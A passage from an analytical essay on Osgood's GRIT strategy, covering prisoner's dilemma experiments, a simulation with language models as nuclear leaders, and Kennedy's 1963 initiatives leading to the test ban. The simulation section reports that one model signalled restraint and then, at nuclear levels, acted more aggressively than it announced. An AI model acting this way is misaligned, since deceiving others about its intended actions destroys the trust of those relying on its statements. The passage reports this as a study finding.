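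Most of the findings were replicated, but the "reformed sinner" who turned the other cheek got rather less cooperation than before. This condition is the closest to GRIT, in which a government with a record of threats becomes conciliatory and stays so. The weaker result may be due to chance or to the absence of an experimenter who expected kindness to work. Lindskold and colleagues may have found more cooperation because the opponent in their experiments explained its change of behavior, as Osgood advised.

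Other experiments with the prisoner's dilemma found that unconditional cooperation usually invited exploitation. It worked mainly in games whose payoffs inclined players to cooperate from the start, where it rewarded what they were already doing. Players cooperated most with an opponent whose cooperation depended on theirs.

### How much firmness

Osgood's rules allow a measured response to an attack. *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) examined how such a response affects later peace offers. Sixty women played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they first threatened their opponent with a ten-point penalty for not cooperating. When a participant imposed the penalty, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points in return. The opponent then began sending promises to cooperate, and kept them.

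At first, participants who had lost 10 points to an equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had lost 5 or 20, but this difference then faded. Lindskold and colleagues presumed it faded because the scripted opponent never punished anyone who took advantage of a promise. Equal retaliation apparently earned the opponent some respect, which it then lost by letting exploitation go unpunished. An opponent who had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse than one who had retaliated equally, but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

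Experiments with scripted opponents also cannot show how two people get out of a conflict when both are free to choose. In *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, Santa-Barbara (1971) studied real pairs playing the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and compared the early moves of pairs who settled into cooperation with those of pairs who settled into conflict. In the cooperative pairs, one member signaled goodwill by cooperating more often than the other, but players retaliated against defections. He called this pattern cautious trust. The pairs that ended in conflict showed unsuitable signals, a lack of firmness, or both. He concluded that these patterns mattered more than the players' personalities.

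Santa-Barbara observed the strategies rather than assigning them, so something else about the successful pairs may have produced both the pattern and the cooperation. Still, his finding fits Schelling's insistence on matching better than Osgood's willingness to continue conciliatory moves when a rival does not respond.

A two-choice game is poorly suited to settling that disagreement because a player who ignores a concession and a player who exploits it both defect.

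Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, added options for players to ask to inspect the other side's level of armament before the move that decided the payoffs, to refuse such a request, or to launch a "sudden death" surprise attack. Some players used inspection to deceive, and some attacked because they feared their opponent, even when the attack had virtually no chance of success.

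Those attacks count against a simple theory of deterrence, in which a rational player avoids a hopeless attack. Pilisuk then repeated two of the conditions with a scripted opponent, who followed either a matching strategy (tit for tat) or a conciliatory one. Both strategies moved participants markedly toward mutual disarmament. Conciliation therefore worked in a game that involved fear, deception and possible ruin, but so did tit for tat, which exposes a government to less risk. GRIT combined with tit for tat did no better than GRIT alone in a prisoner's dilemma with 120 players and six levels of cooperation.

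### Small steps and honest mistakes

The six-choice game is unusual in letting players make concessions of different sizes. In games where players can only cooperate or defect, every concession is the same size. Those games can test whether it helps to announce a policy and persist with it, but they cannot test the "graduated" part of GRIT. Yoder and Haynes came closer to testing this by varying the stakes of the opening round, but their games lasted only two rounds, too few for a series of steps that each depend on the other player's last reply.

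Small amounts of generosity have a better-tested use in repairing mistakes. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar studied noise, their term for errors that make an action differ from what a person intended, such as a network failure that stops someone from answering an email. Noise reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit for tat, but not when the partner returned slightly more than the participant had given in the previous round.

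Suppose Washington makes a concession worth 6, but an error makes it look like a 3 to Moscow. If both sides return exactly what they receive, Moscow gives 3, Washington gives 3, and they stay at that level although neither wanted to reduce its cooperation. If Washington instead returns one more than it receives, it gives 4, then 5, then 6, and Moscow matches each step. Cooperation returns to its original level in three moves, and Washington risks only one extra unit at a time.

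Giving an extra unit would also help offset the undervaluing of concessions that Osgood's psychology predicts, provided the error is small. If Moscow saw every American concession at half its value, an extra unit would not be enough to keep a large exchange going. The errors in the experiment were also accidental and varied from round to round, whereas a hostile image of the enemy distorts every round in the same direction.

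### Language models as national leaders

A recent simulation examined the other half of the exchange, the decision to make a concession. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match it.

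The models chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were conciliatory, beginning with a minimal concession, but no model used any of them in any game, even when losing. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times (6.9 percent of their choices). When the models de-escalated, they reduced the violence without conceding anything.

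No model made a concession, so the games don't show how the models would have responded to one. They show only that the three models did not start a process like GRIT on their own. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for the models to learn than capitulation, or that the models reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation.

Another possible explanation is that the rules of the game discouraged concessions. Every contest produced a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides, so no result left both better off and neither side had much reason to concede. The prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, rewards mutual restraint. Payne's scenarios also began in a crisis, whereas Osgood wanted governments to begin where tension was lowest. An experimenter could test whether the rules mattered by adding a shared reward for peace and scripting one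 side to follow Osgood's strategy.

Some of the results fit the objections of Osgood's critics. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and followed through. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like the rival in Wheeler's objection to GRIT, who keeps his word until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the middle levels, once the crisis had turned nuclear, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

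Another result seems to support Osgood: threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, as the spiral model predicts. GPT-5.2's restraint was not GRIT, because the model did not respond dependably to encroachment. These results come from six games for each pair of models, and the developers have since released stronger models.

### From players to governments

Most of the experiments took place at universities, with only small sums or points at stake. Deutsch's report includes some evidence on the effect of low stakes, from a bargaining experiment that psychologists ran in Louvain, Paris, Utrecht and several American cities. People bargaining for money were more cooperative than people bargaining for points, so trivial stakes do not necessarily make participants look more generous than they are. Results varied markedly between sites, and as much among the American sites as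 among the countries. Local circumstances can evidently change the result, which is a reason to distrust any single laboratory's figure for how often conciliation succeeds.

Participants in prisoner's dilemma experiments risk only points or a little money when they trust the wrong person, while a government may risk its country's survival. The experiments are therefore most relevant to a government whose secure retaliatory force limits the harm it would suffer if an adversary exploited its trust.

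The laboratory games may also have used the wrong kind of payoffs. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) concluded that the arms race was a "perceptual dilemma", based on a survey of United States senators and people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and on the two governments' public declarations. *The Nuclear Arms Race* defines this as a situation in which both sides most prefer mutual reductions and least want to disarm while the other arms, as in the Stag Hunt, but each mistakenly believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

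If that is right, experiments with the prisoner's dilemma may underestimate GRIT in one way and overestimate it in another. Real governments would be less tempted than the participants were to exploit a concession, since they would prefer mutual restraint even to a free advantage. But the participants could see both sides' payoffs, which gave them much of the information that Osgood wanted concessions to convey. They therefore could not misjudge the other side's preferences, the mistake that, on this theory, keeps the arms race going.

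The evidence for the perceptual dilemma is open to doubt. A senator who answers a survey has good reason to say he prefers mutual disarmament, whatever he would do if the Soviets disarmed first. Later surveys asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted. These answers are less self-serving, but they are guesses about other people's motives. *The Nuclear Arms Race* concludes that a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit could solve the dilemma. The limit would supply the stopping point that Osgood's rules lack, but an ambitious rival would also know how long it had to wait.

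The biggest omission from these games is politics. Participants decide alone and can change course in the next round, whereas a president has to win the support of allies, generals and a legislature, and may leave office before the other side replies. Researchers have tried to include some of these pressures. In *A Study of Strategic Doctrines Using the Inter-Nation Simulation*, Crow (1963) studied strategy in a simulated world of several nations instead of a two-person game. People played the leaders, and a set of formulas calculated the consequences of their decisions.

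Adding detail to a simulation does not guarantee that it is more accurate, because every added formula is another assumption about how nations behave. *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project* (Thorson, 1974) reviews the arguments over whether such a simulation is valid and stresses that validity depends on its purpose. A simulation that helps scholars find gaps in their theories may still be a poor guide to what will happen if a government adopts a given policy. Predicting the effects of a policy is the use that matters for GRIT.

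Patchen's (1987) *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* reviewed laboratory experiments and historical studies of real governments and found their results consistent. In both, a policy of general reciprocity, with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition, was generally effective in gaining an adversary's cooperation. This agreement is reassuring because experiments leave out the allies, critics and high stakes that governments face, while historical studies have no control groups. But Patchen's policy is more cautious than Osgood's. It uses initiatives to restart reciprocity when both sides are stuck, so a government following it would return to matching its rival's behavior much sooner than Osgood wanted.

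## Etzioni's reading of Kennedy's 1963 initiatives

The historical case that supporters of GRIT cite most often began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at Columbia University, argued in his article "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) that the months from that speech to Kennedy's death in November were a real trial of a psychological theory of tension reduction. By his account, Kennedy made gestures, the Soviets matched them, and relations improved until the American gestures stopped. Although nobody designed these events as an experiment, and historians dispute whether Kennedy had Osgood's strategy in mind, the case includes the politics that the laboratory games left out.

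### Gradualism

Etzioni had a stake in the result because he had proposed a similar strategy, gradualism, in the early 1960s. One side begins with a series of limited gestures, asking for nothing in return, in the hope of opening communication and building some trust. Arms control follows with a freeze on new weapons, which Etzioni treated as a step toward abolishing the weapons altogether.

Osgood allowed unilateral steps to grow into substantial military reductions as long as the retaliatory force survived. Etzioni kept the unilateral phase mostly symbolic and left serious reductions to a later phase, when both sides would make them. His version is therefore safer for the side that goes first, but it depends more on the power of gestures. He also expected the ideological quarrel to fade as the two societies found more in common, an expectation Horowitz thought naive.

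Etzioni described gradualism as a "maximum gain, minimum regret" strategy. In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a choice brings and what the best available choice would have brought. Suppose Washington loses 1 if it makes a gesture that Moscow ignores, and misses a gain of 10 if it withholds a gesture that Moscow would have answered. Its maximum regret is 1 if it makes the gesture and 10 if it does not, so it should make the gesture without estimating Soviet intentions. This reasoning assumes that gestures with almost no military content can change a rival's mind. If they cannot, Washington has no gain to miss, so Etzioni needed a case in which such gestures had worked.

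### The moves in order

The table lists the main moves, including some that came after Kennedy's death.

| Date | Move | Who moved first | Form | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | Halt to American atmospheric tests | United States | Unilateral, with a condition | Low |
| 10–12 June | Soviet broadcast and printing of Kennedy's speech | Soviet Union, in reply | Unilateral | Some loss of control over opinion |
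| 10–15 June | Reported halt to Soviet strategic bombers | Soviet Union | Unilateral | Low |
| 20 June | Hotline agreement | United States, by proposing it | Negotiated | Negligible |
| 5 August | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Disputed | Negotiated | Moderate |
| 9 October | American approval of wheat sales | Soviet bloc, by asking to buy | Commercial | Political only |
| December | Cut in Soviet military spending | Soviet Union | Unilateral | About £240 million a year |
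| January and April 1964 | Cuts in production of bomb material | United States | Unilateral, after consultation | Moderate |

Kennedy's advisers had worked on the speech for weeks in relative secrecy, according to the Wilson Center's *President Kennedy's Momentous Two Days of Peace and Freedom in June, 1963*. He spoke for 26 minutes, praised Soviet achievements in science and space, and recalled the 20 million Soviet dead of the Second World War. He also asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and the Cold War, according to the U.S. State Department's *328. Editorial Note*. His record had been hawkish. *John F. Kennedy at American University*, a study of the speech's rhetoric, notes that he had campaigned on the missile gap and then built the most formidable military the world had seen.

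Later writers often exaggerate the concession Kennedy announced. The Wilson Center describes a promise to halt all nuclear testing, and Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes a halt to testing until the two sides could reach a treaty. Kennedy (1963), in *American University Commencement Address*, promised only that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and would not be the first to resume, so American underground tests could continue.

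Kennedy gave up little at the time by halting atmospheric tests, because neither country was conducting them. The United States had finished its last series in November 1962, and the Soviets had finished theirs in December. He also kept the ability to resume testing. On 18 June, eight days after the speech, American officials met to make decisions about test preparations, including overseas atmospheric tests and improvements at the Pacific test base on Johnston Island, according to a list of documents in the U.S. State Department's *June 1963*.

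Kennedy said he would halt atmospheric nuclear tests only as long as other countries did the same. This condition makes the halt a better example of Schelling's strategy than of Osgood's. The limit, no atmospheric tests at all, was also as simple as Schelling advised.

### How Moscow replied

The clearest Soviet response to the speech was letting the public hear it. According to the JFK Library, the government broadcast a full translation and allowed newspapers to reprint it. The state newspaper Izvestia, with a reported circulation of more than 4.5 million, carried the text on 12 June, including passages critical of Communism, according to Real Time 1960s' *Izvestia Publishes JFK Speech for Soviet Citizenry*. Bunn adds that the Soviets turned off their radio jammers so that people could hear the speech on the Voice of America. No treaty required the government to do this, and in doing so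 it gave up a little control over the hostile images of America on which it relied. Moscow had some warning, though, since Kennedy's team had informally consulted Soviet officials beforehand.

Soviet restraint on testing is harder to count as a reply, because it began almost six months before the speech. The Clinton St. Quarterly writes that the Soviets followed the American example and agreed not to test in the atmosphere during the treaty talks. Bunn writes, more cautiously, that they paused without a formal announcement. American officials were also unsure that the pause covered every kind of test, since on 21 June Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about a second "suspicious event" near Semipalatinsk, where the Soviets had a test site.

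The Soviet halt in bomber production is weaker evidence of a military concession to Kennedy than the usual account suggests. In that account, which the Clinton St. Quarterly repeats, Khrushchev ordered the halt five days after Kennedy's speech. But he had already told Harold Wilson, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, that the Soviet Union had stopped making strategic bombers and surface warships. Wilson passed this on to reporters in Moscow, according to The Press' *Soviet Strategic Weapons Policy* (1963). Khrushchev's stated reason was the "total vulnerability" of such weapons, and the report does not connect the decision with Kennedy.

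Wettig (2016), in *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964*, prints the Soviet record of Khrushchev's conversation with Wilson and dates it to 10 June. According to the record, Khrushchev said that an air force's bombers would be destroyed on the ground in the first minutes of a war, and that he had called building them a waste of money as early as 1956. Kennedy began speaking that day at 10:35 a.m. in Washington, which was 5:35 p.m. in Moscow, so Khrushchev had probably finished discussing bombers before Kennedy started.

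American records fit that explanation. A February 1960 intelligence estimate, mentioned in a U.S. State Department document collection, had already noted a slowdown in Soviet bomber production. In March 1964 the CIA observed that Moscow had never built long-range bombers on a crash basis. Khrushchev may have publicized the halt in mid-June as a friendly gesture in response to Kennedy's speech, but the speech did not cause the decision to halt production.

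Etzioni also counted an exchange of concessions at the United Nations. On 11 June the Soviet Union let the Security Council approve a Western-backed plan to send observers to the civil war in Yemen. The United States then dropped its objection to restoring the full status of Hungary's delegation, which it had opposed since the Soviet invasion of 1956. Both sides gave up little, but the concessions were unrelated, roughly similar in weight and close together, which is the kind of exchange he had in mind.

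### From the hotline to the treaty

The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. The direct teleprinter link cost almost nothing and could help both sides in a crisis. Kennedy's speech had mentioned a "proposed" direct line between Moscow and Washington as already under discussion, so the agreement was not a response to the speech. The better atmosphere may have sped up the signing, but officials had done most of the work by then.

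The test ban is more complicated because each side had made concessions and pulled back before. In late 1962, Khrushchev gave up his objection to inspections on Soviet soil and offered two or three a year. He believed an American negotiator had told the Soviets that two to four would be enough. Washington asked for more, later coming down to seven. Wettig shows that Khrushchev was still angry about this when he talked with Wilson. Wilson explained that there had been a misunderstanding. Khrushchev replied that in that case the Soviets had misunderstood too, and withdrew the offer altogether.

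This Soviet initiative failed. Moscow made what it regarded as a large concession, Washington thought it too small, and the Soviets took offense and withdrew it. Osgood expected, on psychological grounds, that suspicious parties would undervalue concessions, and the American response is a good example. A chronology beginning on 10 June therefore leaves out an earlier Soviet concession.

The same conversation provides a fairly precise record of the Soviet position on the day of the speech, which is rare in a historical case. Patrick Gordon Walker, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, suggested banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater while leaving each side free to test underground, which would make inspections unnecessary. Khrushchev saw a positive side to this but said he still wanted the underground question settled too. Wilson came away thinking that a full ban was unlikely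 and that a limited one had better prospects.

By mid-July Khrushchev had accepted the limited ban. According to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported from Moscow that he and his British colleague saw no point in arguing over inspections and had agreed to a ban in the three environments as a first step. Khrushchev also agreed to drop France from the list of original signatories in the Soviet draft. The negotiators finished in 12 days, and the three foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August.

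Khrushchev's change of position between June and July is better evidence for Etzioni than the bomber halt, because it came after the speech and concerned something Moscow had been insisting on. But the speech cannot fully explain the change, because the Soviets had already agreed to the high-level test ban talks in Moscow that Kennedy announced in it.

Which side moved first depends on where the account begins. Horowitz credited the Soviets with first urging a test ban and the Americans with first urging the hotline. Khrushchev complained to Wilson that he had once accepted a ban in the three environments and that the West had then opposed it.

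The treaty was a larger concession than any earlier step in the sequence, because it turned a pause that either side could end at will into a formal obligation. But underground testing remained legal. The Clinton St. Quarterly printed the harsh judgment that the two sides signed only because the treaty had "literally speaking, a hole in it", and that it ended up making testing legitimate. The treaty was also politically difficult for Kennedy. Americans had favored testing by two to one in a July 1961 Gallup poll, and he spent two months persuading the public and a divided Senate before the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

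### Wheat and the autumn

In October Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union, Hungary, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia wanted to buy about 4 million metric tons of American wheat at world market prices. The Soviet bloc had asked for the wheat and American farmers would be paid, so the sale was hardly a sacrifice for either government. The difficulty for Kennedy was domestic, as he had spent a couple of weeks seeking support from leaders of both parties without getting anything like unanimity, according to Time's *The Great Wheat Deal*.

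Later that month, with the support of both superpowers, the General Assembly passed a resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Bunn includes the Outer Space Treaty among the results of the thaw, but the two governments did not turn the resolution into a treaty until 1967. Like the hotline, the resolution did not require either side to give up existing weapons, since neither had nuclear weapons in orbit.

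### Inferring cause from sequence

Etzioni inferred that Kennedy's moves caused the Soviet ones because the Soviets repeatedly followed an American move soon afterward with one of comparable weight. The matching is important to the argument because a Soviet government that just happened to be conciliatory would have made friendly moves without much regard to what Washington had just done.

A prompt reply to the speech is weaker evidence of its effect if Moscow was already making friendly moves often. Suppose Moscow had been making one about every two months. If the moves came at random, the chance of at least one in any given five days would be about 8 percent, so a reply within five days would be striking. If a thaw had already begun and Moscow was making one every ten days, the chance would be about 39 percent, and the same reply would be much less informative. The JFK Library reports that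 the two leaders had reopened the subject of a test ban in private letters after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which suggests a thaw, but the withdrawal of the inspection offer suggests the opposite.

The matching is also looser than it first appears. Printing the speech was plainly a reply to it. The testing pause and the bomber decision came too early to be replies, while the hotline and the treaty came out of talks the two governments had already arranged. A historian who chooses from dozens of gestures can pair many of them after the fact, especially since Osgood's theory allows a reply in any field. A stricter test would specify in advance how soon a reply must come and what would count as one.

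Kennedy's earlier efforts to limit nuclear testing offer a rough comparison with 1963. After taking office in 1961, he pledged not to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Soviets announced that August that they would resume, and carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. On 25 September he challenged them at the United Nations "not to an arms race, but to a peace race", again without success. American atmospheric tests resumed in April 1962. Kennedy had therefore already tried both restraint and conciliatory words with the Soviets over testing, and failed. His 1963 speech was fuller and more generous, but conditions had also changed, most obviously because of the missile crisis.

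Kennedy did not keep to a gentle tone either. His West Berlin speech later in June was much harsher about Communism. Osgood had argued that threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility, yet the Soviets completed the treaty within weeks. If the American University speech helped to produce the treaty, Osgood's rule against mixed signals was stricter than it needed to be, at least for rhetoric.

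### Why Etzioni welcomed the lack of military weight

Etzioni conceded that most of the steps were psychological gestures with little military value, and he counted this in favor of his theory. If the two countries had dismantled large forces, relations might have improved because each had become less dangerous to the other. But the military balance barely changed between June and November, so Etzioni attributed the general improvement in relations to the gestures.

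Etzioni's reading conflicts with the game theorists' account of reassurance. In Kydd's model, a rival should learn little from a gesture that an untrustworthy government could make just as easily. An aggressive American government could have paused its atmospheric tests in June 1963 without losing anything. If such a gesture changed Soviet expectations, then Soviet leaders responded to tone and symbolism in ways the model omits, much as Osgood and Etzioni thought.

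Another possibility is that the gestures involved political sacrifices rather than military ones. Kennedy had to defend a test ban to voters who had recently favored testing, and the wheat sale to politicians who disliked it. He would have had less reason to take on those fights if he planned to return to confrontation. Khrushchev let millions of Soviet citizens read a sympathetic speech by the enemy's leader, which would have been poor preparation for a new crisis. On this reading, the moves worked as costly signals, and the case is weaker evidence for the power of symbolism than Etzioni believed.

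The mood may also have improved without much effect on either side's military plans. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, the year Etzioni's article appeared. He could reply that under gradualism, gestures are meant to make later reductions possible, and that Washington ended the trial before they could.

### Why the exchange stalled

By autumn the exchange was slowing, and Etzioni blamed the American side. In a passage reprinted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, he wrote that the administration felt "the psychological mood in the West was getting out of hand", with people expecting more agreements than it wanted to make. Allies, especially West Germany, objected more and more bitterly. The year before a presidential election was also beginning, and the administration did not seem to want further accommodation.

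Etzioni also identified a danger that he thought Washington had not foreseen. The Soviets began making offers of their own, rather than exploiting American initiatives as critics had warned, and "Washington was put on the spot". Ignoring the offers would weaken the new spirit, but answering them would let Moscow help decide where the process went next. Osgood's comparison of GRIT to a conversation allows for this, since either partner may lead, but a government that has chosen its own small, safe steps may not like the ones its rival suggests.

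American documents show that these offers arrived well before the autumn. During the July talks in Moscow, Khrushchev proposed freezing military budgets at their 1963 levels and agreeing on the number of troops in the two German states. He also said he wanted agreements on a nonaggression pact between the alliances, disarmament and a German peace treaty alongside the test ban, according to the U.S. State Department's *197. Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The administration therefore had at least three months to prepare an answer. It may have failed to do so, or it may have decided early on that it wanted little beyond the test ban.

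The offers also differed in kind. A budget freeze would have been a fair next step, though hard to check, while the German peace treaty was an old demand. Wettig argues that Khrushchev had changed only his tactics after the missile crisis. He stopped insisting that the West settle the German question before anything else, but he still wanted a treaty that would end Western rights in Berlin and cut the western half of the city off from West Germany. This makes the West German complaints easier to understand, because from Bonn's point of view the Soviet initiatives that Etzioni saw as in the spirit of détente included the same demand that had brought the superpowers close to war in 1961.

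The episode raises problems for both deterrence theorists and supporters of GRIT. Moscow dropped its insistence on settling the German question first, which had blocked other agreements for years, and it did not take advantage of the test halt and then attack, as a critic might have feared. But conciliation did not persuade Khrushchev to give up his aims in Berlin, and GRIT has no rule for dealing with a rival who makes friendly proposals partly to pursue the original dispute.

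Etzioni could still cite the stall as support for his reading. If American gestures had been driving the improvement, relations should have stopped improving when Washington stopped making them, and he thought this was roughly what happened. However, pressure from allies and voters could have slowed both the gestures and the agreements without either causing the other. Kennedy's assassination left unknown whether he would have resumed the gestures after the election.

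### What continued under Johnson

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, argues in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Etzioni ended his account too soon and missed reciprocal steps that continued under President Lyndon Johnson. These included cuts in military spending, modest troop withdrawals from the front in Central Europe, and reduced production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Bunn's father, George Bunn, who had been general counsel of the American arms control agency, had described some of these steps in a law review article.

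In December 1963 the Soviet Union made the first spending cut, announcing a reduction worth about £240 million a year. Khrushchev was adopting alone something like the joint restraint he had proposed in July. When a member of the British Parliament asked whether Britain would now reduce its own spending, the defense minister, Peter Thorneycroft, said no, because British spending depended on Britain's commitments, which the Soviet announcement did not affect (Hansard, 1963). Osgood would have recognized the problem. An ally of the United States cannot tell from a cut in a total budget which forces will shrink, and a government can easily treat such a cut as no concern of its own.

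Johnson's first move on fissile material came closer to Osgood's strategy than anything Kennedy had done. In his State of the Union address on 8 January 1964, he announced that the United States was cutting its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shutting down four plutonium reactors. He attached no conditions to these cuts but called on the country's adversaries to do the same. In April he announced further reductions, and on the same day Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors and, over several years, make substantially less uranium for weapons.

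These steps had more military substance than the pause in testing, which was announced when nobody was testing, and they weaken Etzioni's claim that the process ended in the autumn of 1963. They also show that the process survived a change of president, which the laboratory relapses had given some reason to doubt. But neither side verified the other's cuts, and Johnson said the country should not stockpile arms beyond its needs, so he was giving up production he considered surplus.

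The moves were not purely unilateral either. According to Bunn, the governments consulted informally on each step before announcing it, although they did not negotiate the details. Khrushchev called this a "policy of reciprocal example". Consultation removes a main difficulty in Osgood's plan, because each government can find out beforehand what the other will accept as a fair reply. It also makes these moves weaker evidence that a concession made without a prior understanding will be reciprocated.

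## What else could explain the 1963 test ban

The superpowers had stopped testing once before, and the Soviet Union went first. On 31 March 1958 it declared that it would halt its nuclear tests if nobody else tested, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (2003). Kennedy attached a similar condition to his own halt five years later. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held no full-scale nuclear tests for nearly three years. If Kennedy's exchange with Khrushchev counts as evidence for GRIT, this earlier exchange does too, even though it ended in the heaviest testing the world had yet seen.

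### A Soviet initiative and its collapse

Declassified American documents show why Eisenhower responded. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe an administration under heavy political pressure. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the world saw the United States as militaristic, and feared that it could lose allies such as Japan and Britain if it refused arms control. A panel of scientists also advised that a ban would preserve an American lead, since the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958. Neither argument required anyone in Washington to trust Moscow more. Public opinion helped force a response, as Osgood expected, but this happened in the United States, which had a free press and elections, unlike the Soviet Union.

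The two governments did not follow the moratorium with further steps. Talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva and stalled over inspection. In January 1959 American officials announced that new data made underground explosions much harder to tell from earthquakes than previously thought, so a treaty would need more inspections. Dulles warned that this would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith". The Soviets were right to challenge the figures. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but it kept the work so secret that no one found the error for several years. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models, private mistakes of this kind are associated with lasting conflict.

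At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not. France, an American ally, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By the summer of 1961, with a crisis building over Berlin, Kennedy was telling his National Security Council that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon". He hesitated because of world opinion. On 31 August the Soviets announced that they would resume testing, and they exploded a bomb the next day. After the third Soviet test Kennedy ordered underground tests, explaining later that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times". The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

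A deterrence theorist can point out that Moscow broke the moratorium at a moment that suited it, with one day's warning. The United States was not ready. Its first test, two weeks later, yielded 2.6 kilotons, compared with 100 or more for the first Soviet test, and its atmospheric tests did not resume until April 1962. But at the end of 1961 American and British experts still thought the United States had the overall nuclear advantage, although they expected the Soviets to overtake it in two or three years if the United States did not test in the atmosphere.

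A supporter of GRIT can reply that both governments were preparing to leave the moratorium. A Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to a more advanced American weapons program. This is what the spiral model predicts, though the diplomat had a strong motive to say it. Osgood could add that nobody had tried his strategy, because a single step is not graduated unless a larger one follows. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the moratorium's end to technical doubts about verification, domestic pressure to test, and each side's desire to win over world opinion. Osgood had complained about the last of these in 1961. The moratorium had been Schelling's best example of tacit bargaining, but his approach did not make it last either.

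### Offers that Moscow had already refused

The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but the idea was several years old. The two sides had exchanged versions of it repeatedly.

| Date | Proposed by | Terms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | United States and Britain | No tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometers | Soviets insisted on a complete ban |
| February 1960 | United States | No tests above ground or underwater, and no large ones underground | Soviets accepted if small underground tests also stopped for a time; talks failed after the U-2 affair |
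| September 1961 | United States and Britain | No atmospheric tests, and no inspectors | Soviets refused |
| November 1961 | Soviet Union | A three-environment ban, with an indefinite halt underground | United States and Britain refused |
| August 1962 | United States and Britain | A three-environment ban, or a complete ban with inspection | Soviets refused both |
| July 1963 | Soviet Union | A three-environment ban, with underground tests left free | Treaty |

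Khrushchev was probably referring to the November 1961 proposal when he complained to Harold Wilson that he had once accepted a limited ban and the West had opposed it. Western governments objected to the proposal's halt to underground testing because they did not believe they could verify it.

Some of the American offers were partly for show. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, recommended proposing an atmospheric ban before the spring 1962 tests, although he expected the Soviets to refuse. Kaysen wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a refusal would leave the United States "in a better public position" to test, though he did not think this was reason enough to make the offer. Moscow could reasonably have seen such proposals as propaganda.

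The final agreement closely followed the draft that American and British negotiators had presented in August 1962. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the American arms control agency, helped to write it. He stresses in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the text was ready once the political conditions were right, and the negotiators needed only days. The speed of the July talks is therefore poor evidence for the power of Kennedy's speech.

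The Soviet Union made the concession, contrary to the usual account. On 2 July 1963, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not ask for a halt to underground tests. He was accepting a standing Western offer, not matching a new American sacrifice. Any explanation of the treaty therefore has to account for why he accepted what he had refused the previous August.

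### The missile crisis and the private letters

Goodby writes that the Cuban missile crisis is generally thought to be the main reason for the test ban. In December 1962, less than two months after the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all" (quoted in American University's *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013). He also offered two or three inspections a year, an offer that ended in a quarrel. His interest in a ban thus revived half a year before Kennedy's speech, without a public gesture on testing from either side.

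Fear of war does not explain the timing, however. The talks of January 1963 failed even though the positions were close. The United States was publicly asking for eight to ten inspections a year, but Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five, and Khrushchev would not go above three. In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add even one more. The Cuban missile crisis had given both leaders a motive for an agreement, but they still could not close a gap of two inspections.

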